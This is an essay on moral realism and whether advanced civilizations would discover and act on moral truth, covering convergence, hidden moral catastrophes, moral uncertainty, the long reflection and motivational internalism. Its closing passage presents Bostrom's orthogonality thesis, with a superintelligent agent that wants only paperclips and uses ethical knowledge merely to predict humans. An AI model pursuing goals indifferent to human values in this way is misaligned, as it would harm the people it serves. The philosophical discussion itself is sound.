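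If civilizations that had never been in contact agreed about morality, conformity could not explain it, and shared psychology could explain little of it if they had evolved separately. Practical pressures might explain why they all keep promises, but hardly why they all think that a forest nobody visits has no value of its own. So if isolated civilizations with very different minds agreed about the forest, that would be fairly good evidence that they had found something independent of them all. Humans have no such evidence, because they can compare their moral views only with those of other humans.

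### The spread of liberal values

In 2016 the philosopher Michael Huemer argued that human history provides evidence for moral realism. He noted that very different societies have moved towards liberalism, which he defines as treating people as moral equals, respecting the dignity of the individual and opposing gratuitous coercion and violence. He thought this had happened too fast for biological evolution to explain, and that a purely cultural explanation would require large coincidences, since so many cultures changed in the same direction. He concluded that people have gradually come to recognise that liberalism is objectively true.

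Nathan Cofnas replied in 2020 with a different history, which Arvan (2021) summarises in *From Rational Self-Interest to Liberalism*. The earliest human societies resembled chimpanzee groups, with dominant males in charge. Several hundred thousand years ago, hunter-gatherers overthrew these males and established egalitarian norms, at least among adult men. Agriculture brought hierarchy back, and hierarchical, militaristic societies exterminated or absorbed the more egalitarian ones. But most people in a hierarchy dislike being abused, so they resisted and demanded better treatment. As societies became more liberal, their members became more empathetic and more averse to violence, which made the societies more liberal still.

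Cofnas argues that liberalism spreads entirely through self-interest and empathy, neither of which tracks an objective moral truth. He claims that if realists and anti-realists would both expect liberalism to spread, its spread supports neither side. He does not claim to have refuted realism.

A realist could answer that liberal values were still more likely to spread if realism is true. But realism alone does not predict which values will spread, so Huemer also has to assume that humans can recognise moral truths and that liberalism is one of them. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that we are products of whatever process led to modern values, so it is no surprise that we consider them an improvement. A total utilitarian, who wants the greatest total wellbeing, might judge the same history less favourably. If the US fertility rate had never fallen below four children per woman, over a billion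 people could be living there now. The utilitarian might also object to factory farming, which did not exist in 1900 and now supplies over 70 billion land animals for slaughter.

The agreement between societies is also less of a coincidence than Huemer's argument requires, because they did not change independently. Britain pressured many countries to abolish slavery, and Germany and Japan embraced democratic values after losing the Second World War. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that modern values might be much more authoritarian if Germany had won, or if the Soviet Union had won the Cold War. If liberalism spread largely through this kind of influence, agreement among a hundred countries is much weaker evidence than it would be if each had reached liberalism on its own.

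Arvan accepts Cofnas's argument against realists who think that moral facts are non-natural and independent of attitudes. But he defends "Enlightened Self-Interest Realism", the view that moral facts are facts about what would best serve an agent's own ends, including ends that come from sympathy. Oppressed people are better off in the long run under liberal institutions, and Arvan thinks their oppressors plausibly are too, since people tend to revolt against oppression. If so, self-interest led people towards the moral truth after all, and Cofnas's history is evidence for Arvan's kind of realism.

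His view makes moral truth depend on what agents want, so despite its name it is not the kind of realism the hope depends on. It also gives the weak little protection against the strong. Asla retells a story by the philosopher Joel Kupperman about the Throgs, aliens who are no more intelligent than humans but have better technology. They conquer the Earth and discover that they enjoy watching a randomly chosen human get flayed alive. Human philosophers try to persuade them that this is wrong. The Throgs listen, but they recognise only duties that come from the conditions of Throg life or from agreements between equals. They find that neither kind of duty applies here, and humans cannot make it in the Throgs' interest to stop.

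Practical pressures push the powerful to treat others decently only when the victims or their allies have some leverage. MacAskill and Moorhouse observe that many groups won better treatment by protesting, striking and persuading others. Chickens can do none of these things, and humans kill some 200 million of them a day. A future society could also design digital minds that never complain about their servitude. A very advanced civilization might deal mostly with creatures that have no leverage.

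### Human values since 1981

Values have in some ways moved apart over the last few decades, although Huemer treats their convergence as a fact that needs explaining. In "Worldwide divergence of values" (2024), Joshua Conrad Jackson and Danila Medvedev analysed answers that 406,185 people in 76 countries gave to the World Values Survey between 1981 and 2022. They compared countries' average answers to 40 questions that appeared in all seven waves of the survey, and found that the spread between countries grew on 27 of them.

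Differences between countries grew most on questions about tolerance and obedience. Between the first wave and the last, the spread in views on whether homosexuality is justifiable rose by 141%, and the spread on euthanasia by 61%. The share of Australians who named obedience as an important quality in children fell from 39% when the survey first reached Australia to 18% in the latest data, while the share of Pakistanis rose from 32% to 49% between Pakistan's first survey and the latest data. Much of the divergence was between rich Western countries and the rest of the world, while countries in the same region became more alike.

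Rising wealth had different effects in different places. Income per person roughly doubled in both Canada and Hong Kong between 2000 and 2020, from about $25,000 to about $50,000. On a scale from 0 to 1, acceptance of homosexuality rose from 0.49 to 0.74 in Canada but only from 0.29 to 0.44 in Hong Kong, so the gap between them grew by half. Huemer could say that such places are moving toward the same view at different speeds, but he could not say this about Australia and Pakistan, where opinions on obedience moved in opposite directions.

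The differences grew mainly over the first five waves and then levelled off, and forty years is a short time in the history of moral change. The survey measures what people think now, whereas Parfit's claim is about what they would think after careful reflection. So the results do not refute him, but they count against the idea that trade, travel and shared media are enough to bring values together.

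### Reflection as a random walk

More reflection might also make people's moral views diverge. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare this to two people walking from the same spot. After 10 metres they are still close together, whichever way each of them went, but after 100 miles even a slight difference in direction will have taken them far apart. Humans have done very little moral reflection so far, so they may agree now only because they haven't reflected enough to diverge.

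Some of the agreement also concerns things that are useful for almost any goal. People who think only pleasure matters and people who think satisfied preferences matter can both support better health care. With enough technology, though, the first group might aim for undifferentiated bliss in which people have hardly any preferences left, which the second group might consider a poor life.

MacAskill and Moorhouse describe reflection as an at least partly random walk through a space of possible views. In a fully random walk, if two walkers start together and each chooses a new random direction every 10 metres, they will typically be about 1.8 kilometres apart after each has walked 100 miles, or about 16,000 steps. This is much less than if they had walked in straight lines, because many of their steps cancel out, but the typical distance between them keeps growing with the square root of the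 number of steps.

Now suppose that something also pulls each walker 1% of the way towards the same landmark at every step. In the long run they will typically be only about 100 metres apart, however long they walk and however far apart they started. A weak common pull therefore matters more than a common starting point, which is encouraging for civilizations that begin with very different values. But the arithmetic is the same whatever the landmark is, so a pull towards a false view could gather civilizations around it as easily as a pull towards a true one.

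The pull also has to act in every direction that matters. If something draws the walkers to the same longitude but has no effect on their latitude, they will keep drifting apart to the north and south. MacAskill and Moorhouse think that subjectivism leaves many directions without a pull, which they call "free parameters". People have to decide which experiences are best, a question that can divide even classical utilitarians. They also have to decide what wellbeing is, whether anything else matters, how to trade one good against another, and exactly how fast the value of more of the same thing declines. MacAskill and Moorhouse think it extremely unlikely that shared human preferences would lead two people to the same answers to all these questions.

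A subjectivist might reply that what counts is what people would prefer after idealised reflection, once they had corrected their mistakes. But there are many ways to idealise. One person may give up an intuition for a simpler theory, while another keeps it. Some people may refuse to end up too far from where they started, and some may not care much about consistency. If there were one objectively correct procedure, it could draw people toward the same conclusions. But people usually become subjectivists because they doubt that such objective standards exist, and MacAskill and Moorhouse ask why a subjectivist should follow the supposedly correct procedure instead of the one she prefers.

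Their argument is strong against the claim that separate civilizations would agree exactly about morality. They require exact agreement because they think small moral differences could eliminate most of the value a future might have had. If small differences matter less than that, two civilizations could disagree about the best kind of pleasure, agree that torture is wrong, and both do fairly well.

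### Superintelligent advisers

A much better reasoner might settle some of these disputes. MacAskill and Moorhouse quote Nick Bostrom's suggestion that our most celebrated philosophers are like dogs walking on their hind legs, barely able to do philosophy at all. Superintelligent AI advisers could be less biased than any human and find arguments that no human would have thought of.

Advanced civilizations could remove some causes of disagreement. Two people may disagree about legalising euthanasia only because they expect different consequences, and good enough evidence would settle that. Others may disagree because of mistakes they would recognise once someone pointed them out. With enough computing power, each person could run billions of simulations of herself reflecting for millions of years, from different starting points and by different methods. If nearly all the simulations reached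 the same view, she would have reason to think that their agreement had a common cause. She could not tell from this alone whether that cause was the truth or some feature of her own mind that every copy shared. Comparing her results with those of an alien would help her tell which it was.

But people who make no factual or logical mistakes may still start from different intuitions and trust different ways of reflecting. Advisers do not remove those differences and may add to them. If developers train advisers in different ways and give them different personalities, people's conclusions may depend partly on which adviser they choose. Someone might also ask an adviser to reflect only within limits, for example by taking a religion or environmentalism for granted.

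Advisers may also be unable to explain what they have found. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine trying to explain the importance of online privacy to a Sumerian priest in 2500 BCE. An argument that would convince someone after a million years of thought may not convince them in an afternoon, and then they can only decide whether to defer to the adviser. If everyone deferred to the same adviser, they would all agree, but their agreement would add no evidence for the view beyond the adviser's own opinion.

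### Would a moral truth pull civilizations together?

MacAskill and Moorhouse think that people are more likely to reach the same moral beliefs if realism is true. There would then be one right answer for everyone to find. But a moral truth would make agreement more likely only if it affected what people came to believe, and their essay mentions two ways this might happen. The arguments for the correct view might be much stronger than those for its rivals, or having a good experience might incline people to believe that it is good.

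Strong arguments seem to produce agreement in mathematics. Two civilizations that accept the same axioms should be able to check each other's proofs. In ethics, however, a proof that several principles conflict does not settle which one to give up, and civilizations with different intuitions may choose differently. Argument would bring them to agree only if their intuitions tended towards the truth despite their separate origins, and Street's dilemma gives us reason to doubt that they would. De Lazari-Radek and Singer would say that reason itself gives them this shared tendency. If they are right, Sidgwick's superior bee would eventually see that its brothers' good matters as much as its own.

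Experience is the more promising source of moral agreement between beings that have little else in common. If Rawlette is right that creatures feel the badness of their own pain directly, bees and Andromedans share at least one piece of moral evidence with us, and it might even help show which experiences are best. But they could still reach different conclusions on questions it leaves open, such as whether the suffering of others matters and whether forests have any value of their own.

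Some naturalists think that moral facts have effects, so they could appeal to a third kind of pull. Arvan mentions Peter Railton's point that repressive moral systems tend to generate unrest, which undermines them. If injustice destabilises societies everywhere, separate civilizations might all learn to avoid it. But this pull depends on practical pressure, so it has the limits that the Throgs and the chickens illustrate. A society that could prevent unrest completely would not learn to avoid injustice in this way.

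MacAskill and Moorhouse find it less plausible than many people do that humans would, after enough reflection, agree with one another but not with aliens or AIs. They argue that shared human preferences are too weak to settle every free parameter. If humans did reach full agreement, something about the world itself would probably have led them to it, and should lead other beings to it too. They therefore think it more likely that either almost no beings with different preferences would converge or a fairly high proportion of humans, aliens and AIs would.

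This seems right about exact agreement, but rough agreement requires much less. Shared psychology might bring humans about as close to agreement on ethics as it has on colour words. Intelligent bees would have a different psychology, so even after equally careful reflection they might still think it a duty to kill their brothers.

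## How could they mistake something else for the moral truth?

If the bees are wrong about their brothers, they may never find out, because their philosophers could all agree and their hives could still thrive. This would be the kind of normative error that Buhler's fifth condition rules out, and a civilization can make it sincerely and after much careful thought.

### Errors that nobody notices

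A moral mistake is harder to notice than a mistake about the strength of a bridge, because a false moral view need not lead to any false predictions. Suppose the civilization with the old forests clears them to make room for happy minds. If it has its facts right, it will get the happy minds it expected, whether or not the forests had value of their own.

Victims who protest can draw attention to a mistake, but victims do not always see that they are being wronged. In *No Easy Eutopia*, an essay in MacAskill's *Better Futures* (2025), Moorhouse and MacAskill point out that it was often not obvious, even to the victims, that practices such as slavery and the subjugation of women were wrong.

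Other victims cannot argue against how they are treated. A pig in a slaughterhouse may scream and struggle, and a person with doubts might notice. But someone who already believes that animal pain doesn't matter will not take the scream as an objection.

Designers could build digital minds that truly enjoy their work, leaving no suffering to notice. This might still be wrong. MacAskill and Moorhouse mention that owning a being with moral status may be wrong however content it is, and that death may be bad in itself, which would make switching such minds off a harm. Asking the minds wouldn't settle this, because they would truthfully say they were happy. Giving them every right that humans have is also risky, because they could multiply until they held most of the votes. If human values are specially important, nearly everything worthwhile might then be lost.

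If it is good to create happy lives, a civilization that stays in one solar system may be forgoing almost all the good it could do. Everybody in it could still be delighted with how things are going, since people who are never created leave no trace.

Evan Williams (2015), in *The Possibility of an Ongoing Moral Catastrophe*, describes a possible wrong that he expects few of his readers to have considered. A bundle of fibres called the corpus callosum connects the two halves of the human brain, and people usually assume that it joins them into a single consciousness. But a dominant consciousness in one half might instead use it to send orders to a second consciousness in the other. If so, the United States contains some 300 million slaves, and nobody has done anything about their boredom and frustration. Williams does not claim that this is likely. He uses it to illustrate that a society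 could be doing something terrible that it has never discussed.

### Williams's two arguments

Williams defines a moral catastrophe as serious, large-scale wrongdoing for which many members of a society share responsibility. He argues that liberal Western societies are probably in the middle of one without knowing it. He assumes moral realism, and he thinks that a Nazi who sincerely believed he was improving the world still lived a morally terrible life.

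Williams's first argument is inductive. Almost every past society had some horrific moral blind spot, and many of the people responsible were proud of how they lived. The Romans kept slaves and crucified people, but they thought themselves civilised because, unlike the "barbarians", they had given up human sacrifice. This was real progress, but they had no idea how much further they had to go. Williams thinks we are in the same position. He adds that the first generation to get everything right will probably have parents who got nearly everything right, whereas his own parents grew up when people took racial segregation for granted.

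The argument doesn't have to rely on present-day values, which it concludes are probably wrong too, to condemn the Romans. Past societies disagreed so deeply about slavery, war, punishment and religion that, if there is one moral truth, many of them must have been badly wrong about something, whichever of them was right.

The argument is weaker when applied to a civilization a million years older than ours. People have also corrected some of their errors, and someone in 1700 who relied only on past experience might have predicted that powerful societies would always keep slaves. Williams accepts that some generation may eventually get everything right, but thinks it would be naive to assume that it is ours. So we can't use the induction to estimate how likely an advanced civilization is to be wrong. It is better evidence that feeling sure is a poor sign of being right, since the Romans felt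 sure too.

The second argument, which Williams calls disjunctive, starts from the number of ways a society can go wrong and does not depend on history. People may be mistaken about who has moral standing, what harms those who have it, how to weigh one person's claims against another's, how to respond to injustice, or what they owe to future generations. On many of these issues they can err in either direction. If human fetuses have the same right to life as adults, the United States has tolerated the equivalent of about a million murders a year for decades. If they have no such right, American culture may be pressuring a similar number of women each year to take on burdens they have no duty to accept.

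Williams calculates that someone who is 95% confident of being right on each of 15 independent issues should be only about 46% confident of being right on all of them. An advanced civilization would face many issues that we can still put off, such as how many minds to create, how much happiness makes up for a given amount of suffering, and whether a billion identical blissful lives are as good as a billion different ones. Suppose it faces ten major questions and has a 90% chance of answering each correctly. If the questions are independent, it has about a 35% chance (0.9^10) of answering all ten correctly, and so about a 65% chance of making at least one major error. To reduce the chance of error to about 10%, it would have to be 99% reliable on every question.

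Independence here means that getting one question right makes the civilization no more likely to get the next one right. Williams thinks that assuming independence makes his own estimate too low, because some errors exclude each other. For example, a society may punish criminals too harshly or too leniently, but not both, so the chance that it makes one of these mistakes is the sum of their probabilities. He is right if the calculation uses a list of possible errors, but his point doesn't affect the calculation with ten questions, because the 10% chance of answering the punishment question wrongly already includes both mistakes.

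Errors on different questions are more likely to cluster. The civilization answers all ten with the same minds and similar methods, and if those are good for one question, they are probably good for others. Suppose there is an 80% chance that its methods are good and get each question right 98% of the time, and a 20% chance that they are poor and get each right only 58% of the time. The civilization is still 90% reliable on each question overall, but its chance of making at least one error is about 35%, compared with 65% if errors were independent. If errors were perfectly correlated, the chance would be only 10%.

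So 65% is probably too high for a civilization that is 90% reliable on each question. But clustering also makes the bad case worse. If the methods in this example are poor, the civilization should expect to get about four of its ten major questions wrong, and it will check its answers with the same poor methods. Nobody knows whether 90% is a reasonable figure, and if Street is right about where values come from, it may be far too high.

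### When close theories come apart

Two moral theories can agree about nearly everything a society is able to do now and still disagree sharply about what it should do once it has more power. So a view close to the moral truth may not be good enough for a civilization whose power is growing.

Forethought's essay on convergence describes undifferentiated bliss, which might suit hedonists, who think wellbeing consists of good experiences, but not preference-satisfactionists, who think it consists of getting what one wants. With unlimited technology, a preference-satisfactionist might create minds whose wishes are very easy to grant. For example, a mind that felt nothing and wanted only for seven to be a prime number would have everything it wanted, but a hedonist would think its life had no value.

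MacAskill and Moorhouse compare choosing a moral theory to fitting a curve to data. Many curves can pass through the same few points and be far apart everywhere else. Popular theories of wellbeing agree about ordinary lives because people judge theories by their fairly uniform intuitions about such lives. But nobody has comparable experience with minds that can be made to any design.

In population ethics, total and critical-level utilitarianism can disagree only about choices that affect how many people exist. Total utilitarians add up everyone's lifetime wellbeing. Critical-level utilitarians first subtract a fixed amount, the critical level, from each person's wellbeing, so a life adds value only if its wellbeing is above that level. If there are *n* people and the critical level is *c*, the two totals differ by *n* × *c*. When *n* is the same for every option, this difference is constant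 and the theories rank the options identically. A society that only asked how to treat people who were going to exist anyway could therefore follow either theory for centuries and make the same choices.

Now suppose that the civilization can choose *n*. With the same resources, it can support one million people who live long and wonderful lives, each with a lifetime wellbeing of 100, or create 100 million digital minds that each exist for one pleasant afternoon, with a lifetime wellbeing of 2. Let the critical level be 5. The values, in millions, are then:

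| Option | Total utilitarianism | Critical-level utilitarianism |
|---|---|---|
| 100 million short lives | 200 | −300 |
| 1 million long lives | 100 | 95 |

A total utilitarian would choose the short lives, because they contain twice as much wellbeing. If the critical-level view is true, that choice is worse than creating nobody.

The civilization could not have discovered the disagreement between the theories from a long record of good results, since those results would have been good under both. Its philosophers could have foreseen the disagreement by thinking about imaginary cases, as philosophers do now. But they would still have had to decide between the theories by intuition.

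### Acting without being sure

A civilization that knows it may be wrong does not have to act only on the moral theory it considers most likely. In *Moral Uncertainty*, MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020) argue that one should maximise expected choiceworthiness when the necessary comparisons are possible. An option's choiceworthiness according to a theory is how strong the reasons for choosing it would be if that theory were true. Its expected choiceworthiness is the average of these values across theories, weighted by one's confidence in each theory.

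Suppose the civilization is 70% confident in total utilitarianism and 30% confident in the critical-level view. The short lives score 0.7 × 200 + 0.3 × (−300) = 50. The long lives score 0.7 × 100 + 0.3 × 95 = 98.5. It should therefore choose the long lives, even though it thinks the short lives are probably better. It would have to be about 80% confident in total utilitarianism before the short lives scored higher.

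The simplest alternative is to follow whichever theory seems most likely to be true. MacAskill and colleagues object that the result then depends on how one counts theories. Someone who is 60% confident in utilitarianism and 40% confident in a rival would follow utilitarianism. If she then notices that utilitarianism has two slightly different versions and gives 30% to each, the rival becomes the most likely theory and she has to switch, even though both versions recommend the same act as before.

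They also argue that people should treat moral uncertainty like any other uncertainty. Suppose Sophie is sure it is wrong to eat a person but unsure whether chickens count as persons. She cannot tell whether she is missing a fact about chickens' minds or a moral fact about what makes something a person. It would be odd if she had to find out which before she could decide whether to eat chicken.

A harder problem is comparing what is at stake on different theories. This is easy to miss in the table, because both theories there measure value in units of wellbeing, and it seems natural to treat one unit as equally important on each. But there is no obvious way to compare the pleasure that matters to a hedonist with the value of a forest that nobody visits. Multiplying all of a theory's values by the same positive number also does not change how it ranks options or gambles. If everything on the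 critical-level view counts for a tenth as much, that view still favours the long lives, but the civilization should now create the short ones, which score 131 against about 73 for the long ones.

MacAskill and colleagues reply that such comparisons often make sense. They imagine Rebecca, who is equally unsure whether pleasure or self-realisation makes a life good. She can have a life with nearly the most possible of both, giving up only one cocktail on the beach and one morning of contemplation. It seems clear that she should take it. The example is convincing but easy, because Rebecca gives up almost nothing on either theory and a very wide range of exchange rates between the two would give the same answer. Where the theories provide no comparison, MacAskill and colleagues propose "variance voting", which rescales theories so that their values vary by the same amount. A civilization could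 also be wrong about which scale to use, which would be another normative error.

Hedging also has drawbacks. If total utilitarianism is true, the civilization in the example gets 100 when it could have had 200. Hedging falls short of the unconditional acceptance in Buhler's fourth condition. And it gives the least protection to a civilization that is very confident and wrong, because such a civilization will give hardly any weight to the true view.

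Williams points out other limits. On some issues no option is cautious. For example, a country may fight too many foreign wars, or too few if it has a duty to rescue people from tyrants. Money spent guarding against one error can't be spent guarding against another. And nobody can hedge against a mistake like the one about the corpus callosum until somebody has thought of it.

### A long reflection

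Williams recommends dealing with errors that nobody has identified by making faster intellectual progress and keeping society easy to change. His example of what to avoid is a constitutional amendment that the US Congress passed in 1861 but the states never ratified. It would have denied the federal government the power to abolish slavery. He thinks even supporters of slavery should have opposed it, because they might have been wrong.

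In *The Precipice* (2020), Toby Ord proposes something similar for humanity as a whole. Humanity would first reduce the risk of destroying itself to a low level and keep it there. It would then begin what Ord calls the Long Reflection, a period in which people work out what they truly want before they try to achieve it. They would not need to answer every question, but they should be confident enough about their broad aims before taking each bold step that might be irreversible. The economist Robin Hanson quotes the plan at length in *Long Reflection Is Crazy Bad Idea* (2021), along with several writers' estimates of how long the period might last, which range from centuries to millions of years.

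Hanson thinks a long reflection would be a disaster. In ordinary life, many small changes add up within a few decades to changes that are impractical to reverse. To prevent such changes for centuries, a world government would have to be far more intrusive than one that only prevented nuclear war or pandemics. People would get used to a static world of discussion, and many would come to see it as ideal. If ending the reflection required a strong consensus, a small group could veto that, and the reflection might continue forever.

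This is a strong objection to stopping all irreversible change, but Ord's proposal can be narrower. He prefers the bare minimum of binding international rules, and a ban on settling other stars would leave people free to change their cities, customs and laws. Hanson himself accepts that it might be possible to slow a few kinds of change for a limited time. A narrow pause is easier to bring about but protects less, because changes to cities, customs and laws would still reshape people's values while they reflected.

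Felix Stocker argues in *Reflecting on the Long Reflection* that humanity could not reach a long reflection without first making the choices it was supposed to reflect on. For example, eliminating the risk of nuclear war might require a global government. MacAskill has suggested that the people reflecting might have enhanced their intelligence, but whether to change human nature is one of the main questions they would need to decide.

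Stocker also thinks that somebody would break the pause. If the first group to settle the galaxy gets to keep it, each group has a reason to leave early, and a stronger one if it expects others to leave. He concludes that if everyone knew this, the chance of finishing the reflection would be zero. That goes too far, because the chance depends on how much a group would gain by leaving first and whether anyone can stop the defectors. But he doubts that anyone could stop them without authoritarian institutions, and setting those up would be another momentous choice made too early. Stocker acknowledges that fast enough computers might finish the reflection in days. That would leave little time for anyone to defect, but the civilization would still have to get safely to the point of building them.

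Waiting can also be a moral error. Stocker lists much longer lifespans among the things people would have to reflect on before introducing them. Williams mentions Nick Bostrom's remark that delaying a cure for old age by one year would lead to more additional deaths than Canada has people. MacAskill and Moorhouse warn that a society could become so anxious about moral error that it stifles the freedom and openness that moral progress depends on.

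Even an uninterrupted reflection could reach a false conclusion, because more time doesn't necessarily correct intuitions that everybody shares. Stocker notes that Aristotle defended slavery and lived in a society that depended on it. Stocker asks what would happen if a civilization could reach its long period of reflection only by creating and destroying trillions of conscious AIs. Its philosophers would owe their position to those deaths, and they might be as slow as Aristotle was to conclude that anything had been wrong.

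## Would they be moved by a truth they had recognised?

Suppose the civilization's philosophers correctly conclude, after reflection, that only experience matters and that the land under the old forests should support happy minds instead. Everyone who checks the argument agrees. Buhler's fourth condition, acceptance, can still fail, because people do not always act on conclusions they agree with.

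Plato, as Mackie read him, thought that philosophers who had seen the Form of the Good would pursue it whatever else they wanted, which is why he was willing to give them unchecked power. If moral facts had this effect on everyone who grasped them, a civilization that found the moral truth would have to accept it. But according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Motivation* (2006), contemporary philosophers uniformly reject the idea that grasping what morality requires produces motivation strong enough to override everything else. They disagree about whether it has to produce any motivation at all.

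### Smith's argument for internalism

Motivational internalists hold that nobody can sincerely judge an act right without feeling some motivation to do it. Externalists hold that someone can, and most of them think moral judgements move people only in combination with a suitable desire. An internalist would expect everyone who sincerely judges that the forests should be cleared to feel some motivation to clear them, although their love of the forests might be stronger. An externalist would say that whether they feel any motivation depends on what else they care about.

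The best-known modern argument for internalism is in Michael Smith's *The Moral Problem* (1994). The problem is that three plausible claims seem to be inconsistent, and Smith (2023), in *The Refined Moral Problem*, restates them roughly as follows:

1. Moral judgements express beliefs about an objective matter of fact.
2. Someone who judges an act right is, other things being equal, motivated to do it.
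3. What motivates people is always a desire, together with a belief about how to satisfy it.

The third claim comes from David Hume. Its defenders point out that facts bear on beliefs and desires differently. If I believe there is milk in the fridge and find the fridge empty, I should give up the belief. But I can keep my desire for milk, and I may go to the shop because of it. If moral judgements are only beliefs, it is hard to see how they could motivate anyone. Noncognitivists conclude that moral judgements are not beliefs. Externalists deny that the connection in the second claim is necessary. Thomas Nagel, John McDowell and others reject the third claim and think a moral belief can motivate someone without relying on an existing desire. Smith wanted to keep all three claims.

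Smith began with an observation that externalists also accept. When good and strong-willed people change their minds about what is right, their motivation reliably changes too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with Jones, who thinks abortion is wrong and protests outside a clinic. Thomson persuades her that it is permissible. Unless Jones is apathetic or weak-willed, we would expect her to stop protesting. Internalists can explain this easily, since on their view a new judgement brings new motivation. Externalists have to find something else in Jones that makes her motivation follow her judgement. Smith argued that it could only be a desire to do what is right, whatever that turns out to be.

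Smith called this *de dicto* motivation "a fetish or moral vice." He argued that good people care directly about justice, equality and the welfare of those they love. On the externalist's account, he said, a woman who comes to think she should help her neighbour wants to help him only because she wants to do what is right and thinks helping him is right.

His charge is awkward for the hope about advanced civilizations, which relies heavily on this kind of motivation.

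Externalists reply that a good person can want to do what is right and also care directly about her friends. David Copp adds that she may have no general desire to do right, only a disposition to start wanting each particular thing she comes to believe is right. In *Smith on moral fetishism* (1997), Hallvard Lillehammer argues that wanting to do what is right is not a fetish, and that caring directly about the things that are right is not always morally better. *Is De Dicto motivation manifestly a no-go?* (Bosco 2025) also challenges Smith's charge of fetishism.

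Sigrún Svavarsdóttir holds a view close to the one Smith attacked. In a 1999 paper she argued that good people have a desire to be moral, which includes a concern for what is honest, fair and kind. This desire helps them come to want to do what they judge they should, and the new desire can then last without the desire to be moral. Jones might volunteer at the clinic because she thinks she ought to, and a year later go there because she cares about the patients, without having to think "this is the right thing to do" each time she comforts somebody.

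David Brink's explanation relies more on ordinary human feelings. He thinks whether a moral judgement motivates someone depends on its content and on what that person already wants. If sympathy is a deep and common human trait, most people will have some desire to do what they morally should for others, though this is not a necessary truth. If Brink is right, some moral truths will be much easier to accept than others. Sympathy would help a civilization accept that it should relieve pain, but it might do little to help it accept a conclusion about trillions of minds that do not yet exist.

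Smith's charge of fetishism seems weakest when people are unsure what is right. It seems sensible for someone who knows her moral views may be mistaken to want to do what is right, whatever that is.

### The amoralist

Brink's main objection to internalism is that we seem able to imagine an amoralist, someone who makes moral judgements but is indifferent to them. If internalism is true, an amoralist is a contradiction in terms, like a married bachelor.

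In Svavarsdóttir's example, Virginia urges Patrick to help victims of political persecution. He agrees that it would be right to help, but he couldn't care less. As Johnson (2001) explains in a commentary on Svavarsdóttir's paper, we are not supposed to imagine that Patrick is lying, weak-willed or confused about moral words. Externalists can simply say that he has no desire to be moral. Svavarsdóttir argues that internalists cannot dismiss this explanation as incoherent without an independent argument that moral judgements must motivate.

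Johnson thinks that Virginia is a bigger problem for externalists than Patrick is for internalists. Virginia can see that Patrick has no desire to be moral, but she keeps telling him about the cruelty and injustice, as most of us would. Johnson argues that this is reasonable only if Virginia thinks moral considerations have some motivating power of their own. Svavarsdóttir (2001), in *Author Replies to Critics*, answers that many of us do give up on people like Patrick. Those who persist may hope that the details will eventually stir some feeling in him, since a description of torture can upset a man who has no interest in whether torture is wrong. This reply seems good enough to keep externalism plausible.

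In *The Externalist and the Amoralist*, James Lenman asks how someone who believes a thing is good but doesn't care about it at all differs from someone who lacks the belief. An externalist can answer that the believer is able to tell right acts from wrong ones, follow moral arguments, and notice other people's moral mistakes. A civilization could be very good at all of this.

Many internalists have weakened their claim to allow for failures of motivation. *Recent Work on Motivational Internalism* describes a move to "conditional" versions, since depression, exhaustion or apathy can leave people unmoved by judgements they still make. Smith, for example, says only that people will be motivated if they are practically rational. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a harder case, in which a woman who has worked for the sick and poor for twenty years decides that she has done enough.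 She loses her motivation but still judges that she ought to continue, and she is neither ill nor irrational in any obvious way. Some internalists reply that her judgement still counts as moral because earlier judgements like it moved her. Others say it is enough that such judgements generally move people in her community. This last version of internalism is compatible with a society that contains many people like Patrick.

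Real people may also be counterexamples. In 2003 the philosopher Adina Roskies discussed patients with damage to the ventromedial cortex, at the front of the brain. They do well on tests of intelligence and moral reasoning and make much the same moral claims as other people, but often fail to act on those claims. They also lack the usual change in skin conductance when they see emotionally charged images, which Roskies took as a sign that motivation was missing. Critics have suggested that these patients don't really have moral beliefs, or that they do have some motivation.

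Much of this debate is about what counts as a moral judgement, so it helps less than one might expect in predicting what a civilization will do. Suppose a civilization understands the proof about the forests perfectly, yet leaves every tree standing and feels no unease. An externalist would say that it has judged that the trees should go and doesn't care. An internalist would say that it has not sincerely made that judgement. The civilization behaves the same way under either description. Supporting the hope requires the causal claim that working out the moral truth will produce a strong desire to act on it in any mind capable of working it out. Internalism about the concept of moral judgement does not imply this.

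### An unwelcome truth

In their essay for Forethought, MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that the moral truth, if there is one, would probably strike most people as weird or even alien. If realism is true, morality could be very different from what people want, whereas a subjectivist's morality stays fairly close to what people want because it is built from those wants.

MacAskill and Moorhouse think this is a problem whichever theory of motivation is correct. If internalism is correct, learning the moral truth could make people want things that are against their interests, so they might prefer not to learn it, much as people dislike lectures about how much they should give to charity. If externalism is correct, a whole society could learn the truth and carry on as before. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest this may be what happens when people come to believe they should give more to charity but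 still don't.

Avoiding a truth is harder than this suggests, because people first have to suspect what it is. The forest lovers could stop funding moral philosophy once its results began to look bad for forests, but they could not easily stay ignorant of an argument that everyone around them was discussing. Staying ignorant would be easier if each person learned ethics from a private adviser and could tell it which subjects to avoid. Even if internalism is true, people could learn the moral truth and resist it, because internalism guarantees only some motivation to follow it. They might feel guilty about the forests for a few weeks but still keep them. Externalism leaves some room for hope, because externalists expect people who want to be moral to act on what they learn. So neither theory gives us much reason to be confident that people would follow the moral truth, though the dilemma does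 not show that they would ignore it.

A smaller example from MacAskill and Moorhouse helps explain the reluctance. You are about to buy your partner a birthday present. You suspect that after countless years of earnest reflection you could no longer justify putting your partner's interests above anyone else's, and would spend the money differently. Would you spend it that way now? MacAskill and Moorhouse suspect that most people today would find the idea of reflecting on the good confusing, expect their own views to survive it, or see their idealised selves as alien creatures whose advice they did not want. This is a guess, though a believable one.

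Tomasik said that he would not feel obligated to follow a book containing the moral truth, and that he would continue to do what he was "most emotionally moved to do" (quoted in Buhler). Unlike Patrick, he cares a great deal about something that many realists would put near the centre of morality, and has written for many years about how to reduce suffering, including that of insects. But his motivation is *de re*, so he might well ignore a moral truth about anything else. An internalist could say that Tomasik is imagining reading the book without being convinced by it. He doubts that there is such a truth, and people do not always predict correctly how they would feel if they changed their minds.

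### The orthogonality thesis

In "The Superintelligent Will" (2012), Nick Bostrom argued that beings more intelligent than humans would not necessarily respond better to moral truths. According to his orthogonality thesis, an agent could in principle have almost any final goal, meaning something it wants for its own sake, however intelligent or unintelligent it is. By "intelligence" he meant skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. A superintelligent agent could therefore want only to make paperclips. It might know more about ethics than any human and use this knowledge only to predict what humans will do.

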